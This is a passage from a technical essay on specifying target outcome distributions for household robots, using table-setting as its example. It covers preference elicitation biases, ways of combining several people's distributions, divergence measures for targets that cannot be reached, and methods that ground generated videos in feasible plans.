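The obvious remedy is to write a longer prompt. *Set It Up* specifies the style of the table, the number of diners and whether any are children, which settles many of the details that a short prompt leaves open. But a longer prompt can make the filling-in worse if a language model writes it. Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten prompts to two image models that have no rewriting step of their own. Kangaroos became distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of the UK, only with the rewritten prompts. (India was a partial exception, because the image models added some stereotypes unprompted.)

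A person can avoid this by writing the extra words, but only for details they think to mention, and the model may still ignore those words. *Exposing Blindspots* tested editing models that restyle a scene for another country and found in early trials that adding cues about the period and context did little to make the results more plausible.

Another remedy is to generate many pictures and select a good one. Filtering greatly improved the dining tables that Kapelyukh and colleagues' robot laid. The raters represented 18 nationalities, which suggests that the default arrangement has fairly wide appeal. However, they were all rating arrangements of a plate, a knife, a fork and a spoon, and that choice of objects had already determined whose dining customs the table followed.

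Selection also works only if the batch contains the right picture. If the left-handed arrangement appears once in 180 pictures, the robot needs about 125 pictures for an even chance of seeing it. More random sampling may not help. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence from language models that raising the temperature, which controls randomness, can't restore variety lost in training. The selector may also share the generator's defaults. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes a scoring model to address this problem, and tests whether such models can recognise cultural details outside dominant Western conventions.

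### Naming the objects and tuning on the household's own table

A robot can also ignore most of the picture. *LVDiffusor* (2023) generates a target position for each object already on the table, given a requirement such as laying it for a left-handed person. It can't add a candle or change the colour of the plates, because its output contains only positions. Other systems need a whole picture. After finding that an ordinary editor had moved an elephant without being asked, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a method that keeps changes within the intended region, described in *Rethinking Where to Edit*.

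If the goal is limited to named objects, the model still fills in where they go. The limit also removes the main benefit of a generative model, which is supplying useful details the person didn't think of. If the household forgot to put out glasses, a model that only arranges the objects present won't add them. A limited goal doesn't protect other objects either. Although a target that covers only the cutlery gives the robot no reason to move a vase, it doesn't penalize knocking one over.

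Fine-tuning on the household's own setting addresses the problem more directly. Gao and colleagues tuned an editor on the objects in the scene, and it preserved the background better than two existing editors. One of those often altered the background substantially, and the other often changed colours across the whole picture. But the tuning only taught the model what the objects look like, and not where people want them. Training an editor to avoid unrequested changes has helped only a little so far. Chen and colleagues' method reduced changes outside the requested area by 8.4%, but when asked to include a cake, it replaced the dish that was already there.

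A model needs evidence from a household to learn where that household puts its cutlery. Kapelyukh and colleagues suggest that a model could infer whether a diner is left-handed from objects the diner has already placed, and they leave learning from earlier table settings to future work. Photographs of those settings would be demonstrations, so tuning on them could also teach the model the household's mistakes.

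## How far people's stated distributions can be relied on

A household that doesn't want its own mistakes copied could tell the robot how often it wants each kind of table. The answer is useful only if people have such a distribution in mind, or can form one that lasts, and if their answer doesn't depend too much on how someone asks.

### Whether people have an answer to give

Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes a view, which grew out of two decades of experiments, that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them. Economists usually assume instead that people already have preferences, which a choice or an answer reveals. The evidence for Slovic's account comes partly from methods of asking that ought to be equivalent but give systematically different answers. If preferences are constructed this way, a household may have no desired rate of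 messy tables until someone asks for one.

Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, and had returned to their starting point after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Simon interprets this as people constructing preferences to serve the decision at hand, without being bound by them later. A robot that recorded the shifted preferences could pursue them for years after the person had dropped them. But the return to a baseline also offers some support to the traditional view that people have stable underlying preferences.

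*The Synthesis of Preference* argues that inherent preferences are everywhere and that research on preference construction may have gone too far. *Constructing Stable Preferences* takes a position in between, arguing that preferences become more stable as people gain experience. This fits the results for the retirement savers, since those with more money saved gave more consistent answers a year apart.

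Most people have sat at thousands of tables, so they probably have settled views on where a fork goes. Hardly anyone has considered how many messy tables a month they would accept in exchange for a faster robot, so they would have to work out an answer on the spot. That answer can still be good, especially with a tool like the one the savers used, but it seems wise to treat it as provisional and ask again a week later.

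### Equal shares for whatever is on the form

When people divide 100% among a list of categories, their answers tend towards equal shares. Psychologists call this partition dependence, because the answers depend on how the possibilities are divided into categories. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start from equal shares and then don't adjust them enough.

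The survey chapter *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* describes an experiment in which business students estimated the probability that particular schools would come first in a magazine's next ranking. Some students had six categories, one for each of five named schools and one for "none of the above". Others had only two, Wharton and everything else, with the other four schools named in the second category. The median probability for Wharton was 30% in the first group and 60% in the second. Both groups read the same names, so forgetting about Wharton's rivals can't explain the gap.

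Those students were predicting a ranking, not saying what they wanted. Two other studies asked people how things ought to be. Bogard, West and Fox (2026), in *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality*, had 165 Americans construct an ideal distribution of the country's wealth. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, had 121 people, mostly students, divide a university's financial aid between income brackets. The table shows each answer next to the number of categories that made up the item, out of all the categories on the form:

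| What people gave a share to | Fewer of the categories | More of the categories |
|---|---|---|
| Wharton's chance of coming first | 30% (1 of 6) | 60% (1 of 2) |
| The richest fifth's ideal share of wealth | 27% (1 of 5) | 48% (3 of 5) |
| Aid for households on $75,000 or less | 49% (1 of 6) | 95% (5 of 6) |

Many of the students in the aid study received financial aid themselves, and their university had recently had a heated debate about it, but the choice of brackets affected them no less. Showing people both sets of brackets side by side and letting the last digit of their student number decide which one they filled in did not help either, as the shares were then 52% and 93%. People also used their own judgement, since they gave the poorest bracket the most money on both forms.

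The size of the effect varies. *Diversification bias and partition dependence* (Li, 2022) repeated the original version of the aid study and another experiment with 607 people. The difference between the groups was 2.1 standard deviations in the aid study, down from 3.5 in the original, and 0.4 in the other experiment, down from 1.3. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) reports that Ding and Feldman's replication of earlier work on probability judgements also found mostly smaller effects, two of which could have been zero. *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice* (Reichelson, Zax and colleagues, 2018) found no reliable effect when people picked sweets from bowls. Filling in a target distribution is much more like dividing a budget than like picking a sweet, so the larger effects are probably the relevant ones. However, people may split money evenly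 partly out of fairness, which is not a reason to spread probability evenly over outcomes such as how messy a table is.

People's stated probabilities are least reliable for rare outcomes. The chance of getting no heads in ten flips of a fair coin is about 0.1%. *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* reports an experiment by Benjamin, Moore and Rabin in which 104 adults estimated it at 6.1% on average when they saw all eleven possible results together, and at 18% when they were asked about it alone. Among 308 undergraduates, the corresponding averages were 2.2% and 4.3%. The experiment tested beliefs about a known probability, not preferences, but a form that asks how often cups should break also requires people to state small probabilities.

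### Splitting "usable" in two

Clemen and Ulu proposed a simple model of the drift in 2008. A stated share is a mixture of the person's underlying share and an equal share:

stated share = (1 − λ) · underlying share + λ/n

Here n is the number of categories and λ is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. Suppose someone's underlying distribution is (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) and λ is 0.3. One form offers the usual three categories, and another has four because it replaces "usable" with "crooked cutlery" and "something missing".

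| | Tidy | Usable, in total | Broken cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Stated on the form with three categories | 0.59 | 0.296 | 0.114 |
| Stated on the form with four | 0.565 | 0.346 | 0.089 |

In the same household with the same cups, a robot lays about 18 more messy tables a year if it matches the second form than if it matches the first. It breaks fewer cups, about 32 a year instead of 42, but the person's underlying distribution implies only seven.

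The model probably exaggerates the breakages. Someone who hates them can write 0 for them, and Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that the pull of grouping was weaker in people with stronger preferences. They also found it weaker in people with more relevant experience, but Li's replication did not find this effect of experience.

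A robot that seeks only the most probable outcome lays a tidy table under either form. It can still go wrong, even with no pull, if someone splits the best category. If the form lists five kinds of tidy table with an underlying share of 0.14 each, "usable" becomes the most probable entry at 0.28, and the robot aims for a messy table every evening.

Asking with both forms lets us undo the pull. The share for "usable" rose by 0.05, and under the model it should rise by λ × (2/4 − 1/3), so λ is 0.3. Subtracting 0.10 from each answer on the first form and dividing by 0.7 then gives back (0.70, 0.28, 0.02). Clemen and Ulu set out the model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, which also develops a correction for people's beliefs about uncertain quantities. In their experiment, the corrected beliefs showed little or no partition dependence. For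 wishes, the correction requires people to fill in the second form without copying the first. It also assumes that they have an underlying share to recover, and people who form their answers on the spot may not have one.

### Ranges that are too narrow

People can give a range, such as how far a fork may be from the plate, instead of filling in categories. People's ranges for facts they are unsure of are usually too narrow. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked for low and high estimates of quantities such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight, and told people how sure they should be that the answer lay in between. The ranges contained the right answer much less often than they should have, and in some cases they were only 40% as wide as necessary. If errors follow a bell curve, a range that narrow contains the answer about 49% of the time when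 it should contain it 90% of the time.

If people state too narrow a range, the robot penalizes misplaced forks too heavily. With a Gaussian target, the penalty is inversely proportional to the square of the width, so a width that is 40% of what it should be makes the penalty about six times too large. The robot then spends time on small adjustments to the forks, perhaps at the expense of something the household cares about more.

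These experiments asked about facts, so applying their result to wishes requires an inference. A person who says that the fork may be 1 to 3 cm from the plate isn't wrong in the way that someone can be wrong about a balloon. But a person asked which tables they would be happy with over the coming year is predicting their own reactions, including to arrangements they haven't seen, and could easily be overconfident in the same way. A designer could check by showing them tables outside the range they gave and counting how many they accept.

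### The same option in different words

Sharpe and colleagues built the Distribution Builder partly because experiments had shown that people choose differently between the same options when the description changes. In the best-known example, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), a disease threatens 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between the same two options, described as 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and only 22% took the certain one.

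This error affects choices directly, so applying it to wishes requires a smaller inference. A designer could describe a faster robot by saying that "98 evenings in 100 end without a breakage" or that it "breaks a cup every seven weeks". The two descriptions are equivalent, but more households would probably accept the robot if given the first. Its target would then permit breakages that the same household would have refused if given the second.

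Examples on a form can have a similar effect. *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* describes a study in which people put the chance of death from "any disease" at 55%, but the chance of death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" at 40%. The unusual examples seem to have drawn attention away from common diseases. Splitting a category usually raises the estimate rather than lowering it, so a designer can't assume that more detail will push answers in a known direction.

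Sharpe and colleagues respond by making the alternatives as close as possible to those people really face, and describing them in terms that matter to the person. For the robot, that could mean showing photographs of the tables laid over a month, with the time each took. This leaves fewer arbitrary choices in the wording, but the designer still has to pick the photographs, and a highlighted default could attract answers, as the recommended income did with savers.

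### Wanting the wrong thing

Someone can state a wish clearly and consistently and still be disappointed when it comes true. Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Location, Location, Location*, studied college students whose university assigned them to houses by lottery. The students expected to be much happier in the desirable houses than in the undesirable ones. After moving in, students in both kinds of house reported being about equally happy. They had given too much weight to features that differed between the houses, such as location, and too little to their social life, which was much the same everywhere.

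Any procedure that sets outcomes side by side makes this mistake more likely, because it draws attention to the differences. Suppose a person expects a tidy table to improve their mood over a usable one by twice as much as it really will, and doubles the other differences too. If a designer converts those predictions into a target, the effect is the same as doubling the robot's rewards, which raises the share of tidy tables from 70% to about 86%. The robot would then lay too many tidy tables, which could make dinner late.

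The students mispredicted how satisfied they would be. That makes their wishes wrong only if the point of getting a house, or having a table laid a certain way, is to feel satisfied with it. A person might want the table laid properly out of respect for a guest and not care whether it makes anyone happier. Where satisfaction is the point, the remedy is to let people live with the way the robot lays the table for a few weeks and then revise the target.

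### A structured way of asking

Engineers and medical researchers who need probabilities from experts use protocols designed to limit these errors. One of the best known is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by O'Hagan and Oakley. A facilitator first trains the experts in making probability judgements and gives them a shared summary of the evidence. Each expert then works alone. In one version, they first set the highest and lowest plausible values, which discourages them from fixing on an initial guess. They then pick a median, which they judge the true value equally likely to fall above or below, and split each half the same way. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group. After discussing why they differ, the experts agree on one distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after listening to them.

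When people split a range into n equally probable parts, partition dependence should not distort their answers, because its formula leaves a probability of 1/n unchanged however strong the pull towards 1/n is. *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* makes the same point for a more general model: if people report equal probabilities, their underlying probabilities are equal. It is therefore safer to fix the probabilities and let people move the boundaries than to fix the boundaries and ask for the probabilities. This works for the distance between fork and plate, but not for outcomes such as a tidy table or a broken cup, which have no boundary to move. SHELF also has a version in which experts place chips in bins, much like the markers in the Distribution Builder, and there the choice of bins could again affect the answers.

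The evidence that the whole protocol helps is encouraging but limited. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation Using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2021) compared three ways of combining experts' judgements for a clinical trial. All three produced distributions that scored better than the individual experts' did, and SHELF's scored best. But this was a single exercise, and the distributions could be scored only because the quantities had true values. If a household says it wants messy tables 28% of the time, no later measurement can show whether that figure was right. The impartial observer is also harder to make sense of for preferences, because a person with no stake in the plates has no reason to prefer blue ones.

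### Combining several people's distributions

If a household can't agree on one distribution, the designer has to combine several. Averaging is the obvious method. Multiplying is the main alternative: for two people, multiply their probabilities for each outcome, take the square root, and rescale the results to add up to one. (Without the square root, two people who agreed exactly would get a sharper target than either had asked for.)

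Suppose one person nearly always wants blue plates, another nearly always wants white ones, and both will put up with a mixture now and then:

| | Blue | Mixed | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Second person | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Averaged | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.405 |
| Multiplied | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Neither combined distribution matches the one either person stated. Averaging amounts to taking turns, so each person gets their favourite on about two evenings in five and, just as often, the colour they can't stand. Multiplying makes the mixed set the most common result, at 52%, although each person asked for it only 19% of the time. The multiplied target is bad for them if both would rather take turns, but it may be the better one if each finds the other's colour unbearable. Their distributions don't show which is the case, so the designer would also have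 to ask them about the combined result.

Designers can also choose between averaging and multiplying people's distributions without noticing. An agent that minimises its average reverse KL divergence from each person's distribution reaches the multiplied target, while one that minimises the average forward KL reaches the averaged target. Averaging people's rewards and then converting the result into a target also gives the multiplied one.

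Averaging people's distributions keeps an outcome that one person rules out, while multiplying them removes it. If one person gives broken cups a probability of 0.02 and another gives them 0, the averaged target still includes a broken cup one evening in a hundred, and the multiplied target includes none. This lets any one person veto breakages, which is useful, but people can also veto outcomes by accident. If the second person writes 0 for blue plates because she forgot that her grandmother likes them, multiplying removes them for the whole household.

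## What happens when the target cannot be reached

A household can agree on a target that its robot can't reach. How likely this is depends on where the target came from. Demonstrated outcomes were at least possible for whoever demonstrated them. A generated outcome may never have happened. For example, an image model can draw six matching glasses for a household that owns four, or a fork that passes through the rim of a plate. People asked what they want can also describe any outcome, possible or not, unless something restricts their answers.

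### Sharing out the missing probability

Suppose the robot's gripper is too clumsy to lay a tidy table. The target is still (0.70, 0.28, 0.02), but the robot can now produce only usable tables and broken cups, in whatever proportion it chooses.

The forward KL is infinite for every policy, because the target gives 0.70 to an outcome that the robot never produces. A robot that always lays a usable table therefore scores no better than one that breaks a cup every evening. The reverse KL stays finite, since it averages only over what the robot does. It is lowest when the robot keeps the two remaining outcomes in their original proportions:

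q = (0, 0.28/0.30, 0.02/0.30) = (0, 0.933, 0.067)

The divergence is then −ln 0.30, or 1.20. The robot ignores the outcome it can't reach, as a designer would hope, but it also breaks a cup one evening in 15 instead of one in 50. Minimizing the reverse KL redistributes the target's 70% for tidy tables among the reachable outcomes, including broken cups, in proportion to their target probabilities.

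The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives the same answer, and so does the forward KL if the designer drops the infinite term. These divergences disagree only when the robot can't mix the reachable outcomes freely, as with the simulated vehicle whose predicted position always had to be a single bell curve. Under the cross-entropy objective, the robot seeks the most probable reachable outcome, so it lays a usable table every evening and avoids the extra breakages.

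### When the target and the reachable outcomes don't overlap

The problem is worse when every reachable outcome has zero probability under the target. Suppose all the generated pictures of a laid table include a candle and the household has no candles. Reverse KL and cross-entropy are then infinite for both a neatly laid table without a candle and a heap of cutlery on the floor.

Generative models rarely give an outcome a probability of exactly zero, but the tiny probabilities they give instead are hardly more useful, because the models aren't trained to get the differences between them right. If a model gives the neat table a log-probability of −5,000 and the heap −4,990, a robot that matches the model's distribution will choose the heap about 22,000 times as often as the table.

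Finite divergences can fail here as well. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, whenever two distributions don't overlap, however close together they are. *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this weakens the learning signal. *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (2025) finds the same problem with total variation, another common measure, when comparing a learned model of an environment with the real one. The classifier-based rewards have the problem too. Ghasemipour and colleagues note that their forward-KL reward doesn't discourage an agent from spending far more time in a place than the expert does. That reward is zero in any state the expert never visits, so an agent stuck outside the target would get zero wherever it went.

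One remedy is to smooth the target by mixing in a small amount of a uniform distribution. This makes the reverse KL finite, but it gives the neat table and the heap the same probability, so the robot still has no reason to prefer the neat one. Smoothing also weakens prohibitions. If the target gives broken cups a probability of 0, mixing in 3% of a uniform distribution over the three outcomes raises it to 0.01, and a robot that matches the smoothed target will break cups on one evening in a hundred, on average.

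Adding noise to the outcomes works better, because it gives nearby outcomes more probability than distant ones. Suppose the target puts the fork exactly 2 cm from the plate, but the robot can only place it at 5 cm or 10 cm. If the designer blurs the target with a bell curve that has a standard deviation of 1 cm, a robot that matches the blurred target will almost always choose 5 cm. With a standard deviation of 10 cm, it will choose 10 cm on 43% of evenings. The robot's behavior therefore depends heavily on the width of the blur, which the original target doesn't specify.

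The other common remedy is the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times how far it moves. The two fork positions have Wasserstein distances of 3 cm and 8 cm from the target, so the robot can tell which is better even though neither overlaps the target. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance so that a model of an environment always has a direction in which to improve.

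It also gives the clumsy robot a different answer. The cheapest way to deal with the 70% for tidy tables is to move all of it to the nearest reachable outcome, and somebody has to define "nearest":

| How the clumsy robot chooses | Usable | Broken cup |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.933 | 0.067 |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 0 |
| Wasserstein, with distance measured by how much the household minds | 0.98 | 0.02 |
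| Wasserstein, with distance measured in changed pixels | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The third row is close to how a sensible person would follow the instruction, because usable tables replace the tidy ones and the share of breakages doesn't change. In the last row, the robot treats a table with a chipped cup as the closest outcome to a tidy table, because a chipped cup changes fewer pixels than a whole table of crooked cutlery. The Wasserstein distance can preserve the intent of a target only if the distance between outcomes reflects what people care about.

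### Demonstrations from another body

Demonstrations are usually a milder case, because the robot can do most of what the expert did, or something close to it. *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (2023) tested a method that also uses the Wasserstein distance. The demonstrations came from simulated experts whose bodies differed from the learner's, including an ant with one leg amputated and a half-cheetah with a much shorter torso. The method was generally more robust to the mismatch than three alternatives.

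*State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) replaces the target instead. It keeps a store of the agent's own runs and updates the store so that its states get closer to the expert's. To measure how close they are, it trains a network g, called a critic, and calculates

W = max over g of [average of g over the expert's states − average of g over the stored states]

where g can change by at most 1 per unit of distance between states. This is the Wasserstein distance written in another form. The agent then imitates the stored runs and not the expert. It has already produced every one of them, so they are certainly possible for its body, and they come with the actions that the expert's recordings lack. The method can still settle for too little, because the store contains only what the agent has happened to do so far.

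### Six ways to reach a box

When a target includes several good outcomes, a robot can aim for another if one is blocked. Conkey and Hermans tested this with a simulated seven-jointed arm that had to move its hand to where it could grasp a box of sugar. Their target was a mixture of six groups of hand poses around the box, with the palm facing one of its sides. Each group had a bell curve over positions and a similar distribution over orientations.

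The box was put in 100 random places on a table, and 100 poses were drawn from the target for each place. On average, the arm couldn't reach about 40 of the 100 poses, and 2.4 of the six groups were mostly out of reach. A planner that picks a pose at random and heads for it would therefore often fail, so engineers normally check first whether some combination of joint angles achieves the pose.

Conkey and Hermans's planner used the whole mixture as its goal, without this check. Over ten runs per box position, 96.4% of its plans ended at a group that the arm could reach. Choosing among the six groups at random would have picked a reachable one about 60% of the time. In the other 3.6% of runs, the planner got stuck on a poor solution that small changes couldn't improve.

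This works because the planner searches over changes in joint angles and calculates where each one would put the hand. It therefore considers only poses the arm can reach, and uses the target just to rank them. The loss was an approximate cross-entropy, which did not reward spreading attempts over all six groups, so the planner could settle on any one that was available.

The experiment suited the method in two ways. Any of the six groups was an acceptable target, so the method could safely ignore the unreachable ones. The bell curves also gave every position some probability, which provided a direction to move in even when the hand was far from the box. A single generated picture offers neither advantage. The arm also only had to reach the box, not pick it up.

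### Videos of impossible events

Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in their survey *Robotic Video World Models* that even the best video models still show objects appearing, disappearing or deforming in ways that physics doesn't allow. A visually accurate prediction may still not be executable on a given robot, as Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) point out in another survey, *From Video to Control*. They count physical feasibility among the most pressing gaps in the field.

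Ziakas, Bar and Russo (2026), in *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models*, show what these failures look like in two simple simulations. In Push-T, a disc has to push a T-shaped block into a given position. In Wall, an agent has to get round a barrier. They gave the video model Wan 2.1 pictures of the start and the goal, and used it to generate the frames between. In some videos the disc passed through the block or teleported to the goal. In others the block changed shape from frame to frame, or the agent in Wall was in two places at once.

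Their method, GVP-WM, looks for a possible plan that resembles the impossible one. It relies on a world model, which has learned to predict what each action will do. The world model turns every picture into a list of numbers z. GVP-WM then chooses the states z and the actions a together, to minimise

λ_v · (difference in direction between z and the video) + λ_g · (distance from the last z to the goal) + λ_r · (size of the actions)

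subject to the condition that each state is what the world model predicts from the recent states and actions. The search starts from the video itself. At first it can break this condition cheaply, but the penalty grows with every round, until the plan has to obey the world model. The robot carries out the first action, looks again and replans.

These are the success rates on Push-T when the goal was 25 steps away, with 50 attempts behind each figure:

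| Use of the video | Video model as supplied | Video model tuned on 100 demonstrations | Video of an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the video's states and look only for actions | 8% | 12% | 60% |
| Adjust the states to obey the world model (GVP-WM) | 56% | 82% | 98% |
| Ignore the video | 68% | 68% | 68% |

Adjusting the states made a very large difference. But with the untuned video model, the robot did better when it ignored the video (68%) than when it used it (56%). That gap could be chance with so few attempts, though a separate search method that used no video also beat GVP-WM with untuned videos in four of five settings. A plan that projection has made possible can still be a bad plan. In the examples Ziakas and colleagues illustrate, GVP-WM also failed when the video showed the disc passing through the block or teleporting.

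The method performed much better with blur. Averaging every ten neighbouring frames of an expert's video reduced success at 25 steps only from 98% to 82%, while UniPi, which infers its actions directly from the frames, fell from 52% to almost zero. A blurred video still shows the general direction of the plan, but a video in which the disc teleports doesn't show how to push the block.

As with the Wasserstein distance, the choice of similarity measure matters. GVP-WM compares only the direction of the two vectors, not their size. When Ziakas and colleagues used the ordinary squared difference instead, success with the tuned video model dropped from 82% to 64%.

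The tests were easier than a home would be in two ways. First, the goal pictures came from expert runs of the same length, so the goal was always reachable and only the route could be impossible. If the goal picture itself showed a fork passing through a plate, GVP-WM would have no reachable goal. Second, the world model for Push-T had trained on 18,500 expert runs in the same simulation, and anyone with that many recordings could fit a target to them directly. Even with that training, the world model only estimates what is possible, and Ziakas and colleagues acknowledge that its mistakes can produce infeasible plans however good the video is.

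### The video as one term among several

A robot following GVP-WM tries to stay close to everything in the video. Dai, Bharadhwaj and Losey (2026), in *CASTER*, argue that it should stay close only to the parts that matter. They write the problem as

minimise ‖φ(motion of the real objects) − φ(motion of the objects in the video)‖

subject to a high probability that the task succeeds and a high probability that the robot can carry out the motion. The function φ picks out the relevant features. For pouring water, the path of the jug hardly matters as long as the robot keeps it upright, so φ can leave the path out.

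CASTER starts with 20 generated videos of a person doing the task in the robot's own surroundings. A vision-language model discards videos that don't seem to show the task completed. A language model then lists which objects matter to each other, such as a kettle and a cup, and which aspects of their relative motion to track. CASTER averages these features over the remaining videos, giving more weight to moments when the videos agree. Finally, it searches for a robot motion in a simulated copy of the scene, rejecting motions that exceed the joint limits or hit other objects too hard.

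CASTER therefore uses the spread of the videos differently from matching. If the hand approaches a bowl from the left in half the videos and from the right in the others, a matching robot should do each half the time, while CASTER treats the disagreement as a sign that the side doesn't matter. This gives the robot more room to adapt than a single picture would. But the videos may agree only because of habits in the training data, and CASTER will hold the robot to those habits too.

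Dai and colleagues also work out when a faulty video is good enough. Let σ be the typical (root-mean-square) error in the video's features and ρ the largest error that the search can repair without losing the point of the task. Then

P(the video is close enough) ≥ 1 − σ²/ρ²

If the typical error is 2 cm and the search can repair errors of up to 5 cm, at least 84% of videos are close enough. If the search can repair only 2.5 cm, the guarantee falls to 36%. There is plenty of room for repair when placing a banana in a pan, but very little when pushing an object into a crowded box. The bound makes the strong assumption that a video within the repairable range always leads to success.

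They compared CASTER on a real robot arm with two simpler methods. One copies the motion of the object in the video directly. The other looks for a feasible motion in the simulated scene, but tries to match the object's position at every moment. These are some of the 12 tasks:

| Task | Copy the motion | Feasible, match every moment | CASTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 14.3% | 28.6% | 100% |
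| Toast bread | 28.6% | 14.3% | 90.5% |
| Pour from a kettle | 57.1% | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| Cover a bucket | 42.9% | 28.6% | 33.3% |
| Draw on a whiteboard | 14.3% | 9.5% | 28.6% |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 32.1% | 42.5% | 76.6% |

Requiring the motion to be feasible raised the average by about 10 points, and relaxing what the robot had to match raised it by another 34. In the second step, CASTER both tracks fewer features and draws on many videos, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped more. CASTER did no better than the simpler methods on the kettle and the bucket, where the simulation was wrong. The real kettle turned in the gripper when the robot squeezed its handle, and the bucket had a hinged handle that the simulation treated as rigid.

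The working system also lacks one of the two constraints. It checks whether the videos show the task completed, but the search doesn't check whether the robot's final motion still completes it. Checking the videos only partly makes up for this. For two of the video models that Dai and colleagues tried, the check accepted similar numbers of videos, 55 and 52 out of 80, but the robot succeeded 79.8% of the time with one model and 47.6% with the other.

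Such a check still deals with plans that are feasible but wrong for the task. DreamZero's video showed the robot passing a marker from hand to hand instead of drawing a line. Every movement was possible, so a method that only made the video feasible would have left the plan unchanged.

### Deciding what to give up

The designer of GVP-WM's objective decides what the robot gives up when it cannot follow the video. On Push-T, Ziakas and colleagues gave the goal ten times the weight of the video, so the robot gives up the video's route before it gives up the goal. In CASTER, a language model makes much of this decision. With the reverse KL, nobody makes it, and the clumsy robot breaks more cups as a result.

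The Distribution Builder's budget lets the person whose goal it is choose what to sacrifice before anyone acts on the answer. A household could do the same with a form that offers only what the robot can achieve. The form might offer a usable table every evening if the robot takes half an hour, or a breakage every 15 evenings if it takes five minutes. This remedy seems the most likely to preserve the intent of the target, because the person decides which part of an unreachable target matters most instead of leaving that to a formula.

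But while financial markets supply the prices needed to budget for retirement income, somebody would have to measure what a robot can do before drawing up the form. The robot's limits also change from moment to moment. In Conkey and Hermans's experiment, the number of poses within reach varied widely with the position of the box, and people won't fill in a new form each time it moves. It makes more sense to ask them about lasting limits, such as a clumsy gripper, and leave temporary ones to a planner that considers only reachable outcomes.

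A robot should refer some impossible targets back to the person who set them. If a household asks for six places but owns five plates, an infinite divergence at least shows that something is wrong, and the robot could stop and ask. Smoothing the target to make the divergence finite removes that warning, and the robot may lay five places without anyone noticing until the meal.

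## How much people must supply, and how the sources are combined

The human effort needed to give a robot a target outcome distribution ranges from typing one line to hundreds of hours of work, depending on the source. If the robot later stops to ask about a missing plate, answering takes a person a few seconds.

Few researchers report how long people spent. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports it for contractors who were paid to explore a simulated arena and score imagined behaviour in it, for a method called ReQueST. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) needed far less from people. Its method, DITTO, used four examples per person to teach a language model how that person writes emails.

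| What people provide | Amount in one study | Skill it takes | For a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings of the task | 5 runs of 1,000 steps (SMILING, with programs as the experts) | Doing the task well | Record again |
| Practice at controlling a robot | About 500 hours (DreamZero) | Operating the robot remotely | Type an instruction |
| A prompt for an image model | One line, which the robot wrote itself (DALL-E-Bot) | Almost none | Write another line |
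| A whole distribution | 100 markers, placed twice (Distribution Builder) | Thinking in probabilities | Build another |
| Choices between two outcomes | Thousands to hundreds of thousands (typical for language models) | Telling which is better | Usually choose again |
| Examples of good writing | 4 emails (DITTO) | Writing or editing | Nothing more for similar emails |
| Exploration, then scores for imagined behaviour | 160 hours, then 10 hours (ReQueST) | Steering safely and spotting danger | Score again, reuse the exploration |

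The range for pairwise choices comes from Shaikh and colleagues. At ten seconds each, 10,000 choices would take one person about 28 hours. A company can divide that work among many paid workers, but a household can do so only if it accepts a target fitted to other people's choices. A hundred markers are enough for the Distribution Builder only because its outcomes differ in income alone.

### Work that other people have already done

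Writing a prompt takes little effort because other people have already done most of the work by producing the model's training data. If each caption used to train DALL-E 2 took five seconds to write, 300 million of them would represent about 200 years of full-time work, not counting the photography. Nobody has to repeat that work for a new task, which is a large part of the appeal of generative models.

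Tuning a model on human ratings takes more human labour. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that people must curate the data, write the guidelines, and choose and pay the annotators, and that each step can introduce bias. Most of the studies they considered recruited workers only from the United States, or from there and Southeast Asia. In two of the studies, annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

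Selecting good samples also takes human work, even when software does it, because people have to check the software. In *WorldPhy* (2026), annotators compared 50 pairs of generated robot videos, and an automatic scorer's choice matched theirs in 39 pairs.

### Reweighting a pretrained model

Most working systems mix sources. A common mixture starts with a generative model and adjusts it to people's choices. Write p0 for the pretrained model's distribution and r for a reward learned from choices between pairs of outcomes (a reward that can itself be read as a distribution). Standard RLHF looks for the policy, with achieved distribution q, that maximises

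[average of r(x) under q] − β · KL(q||p0)

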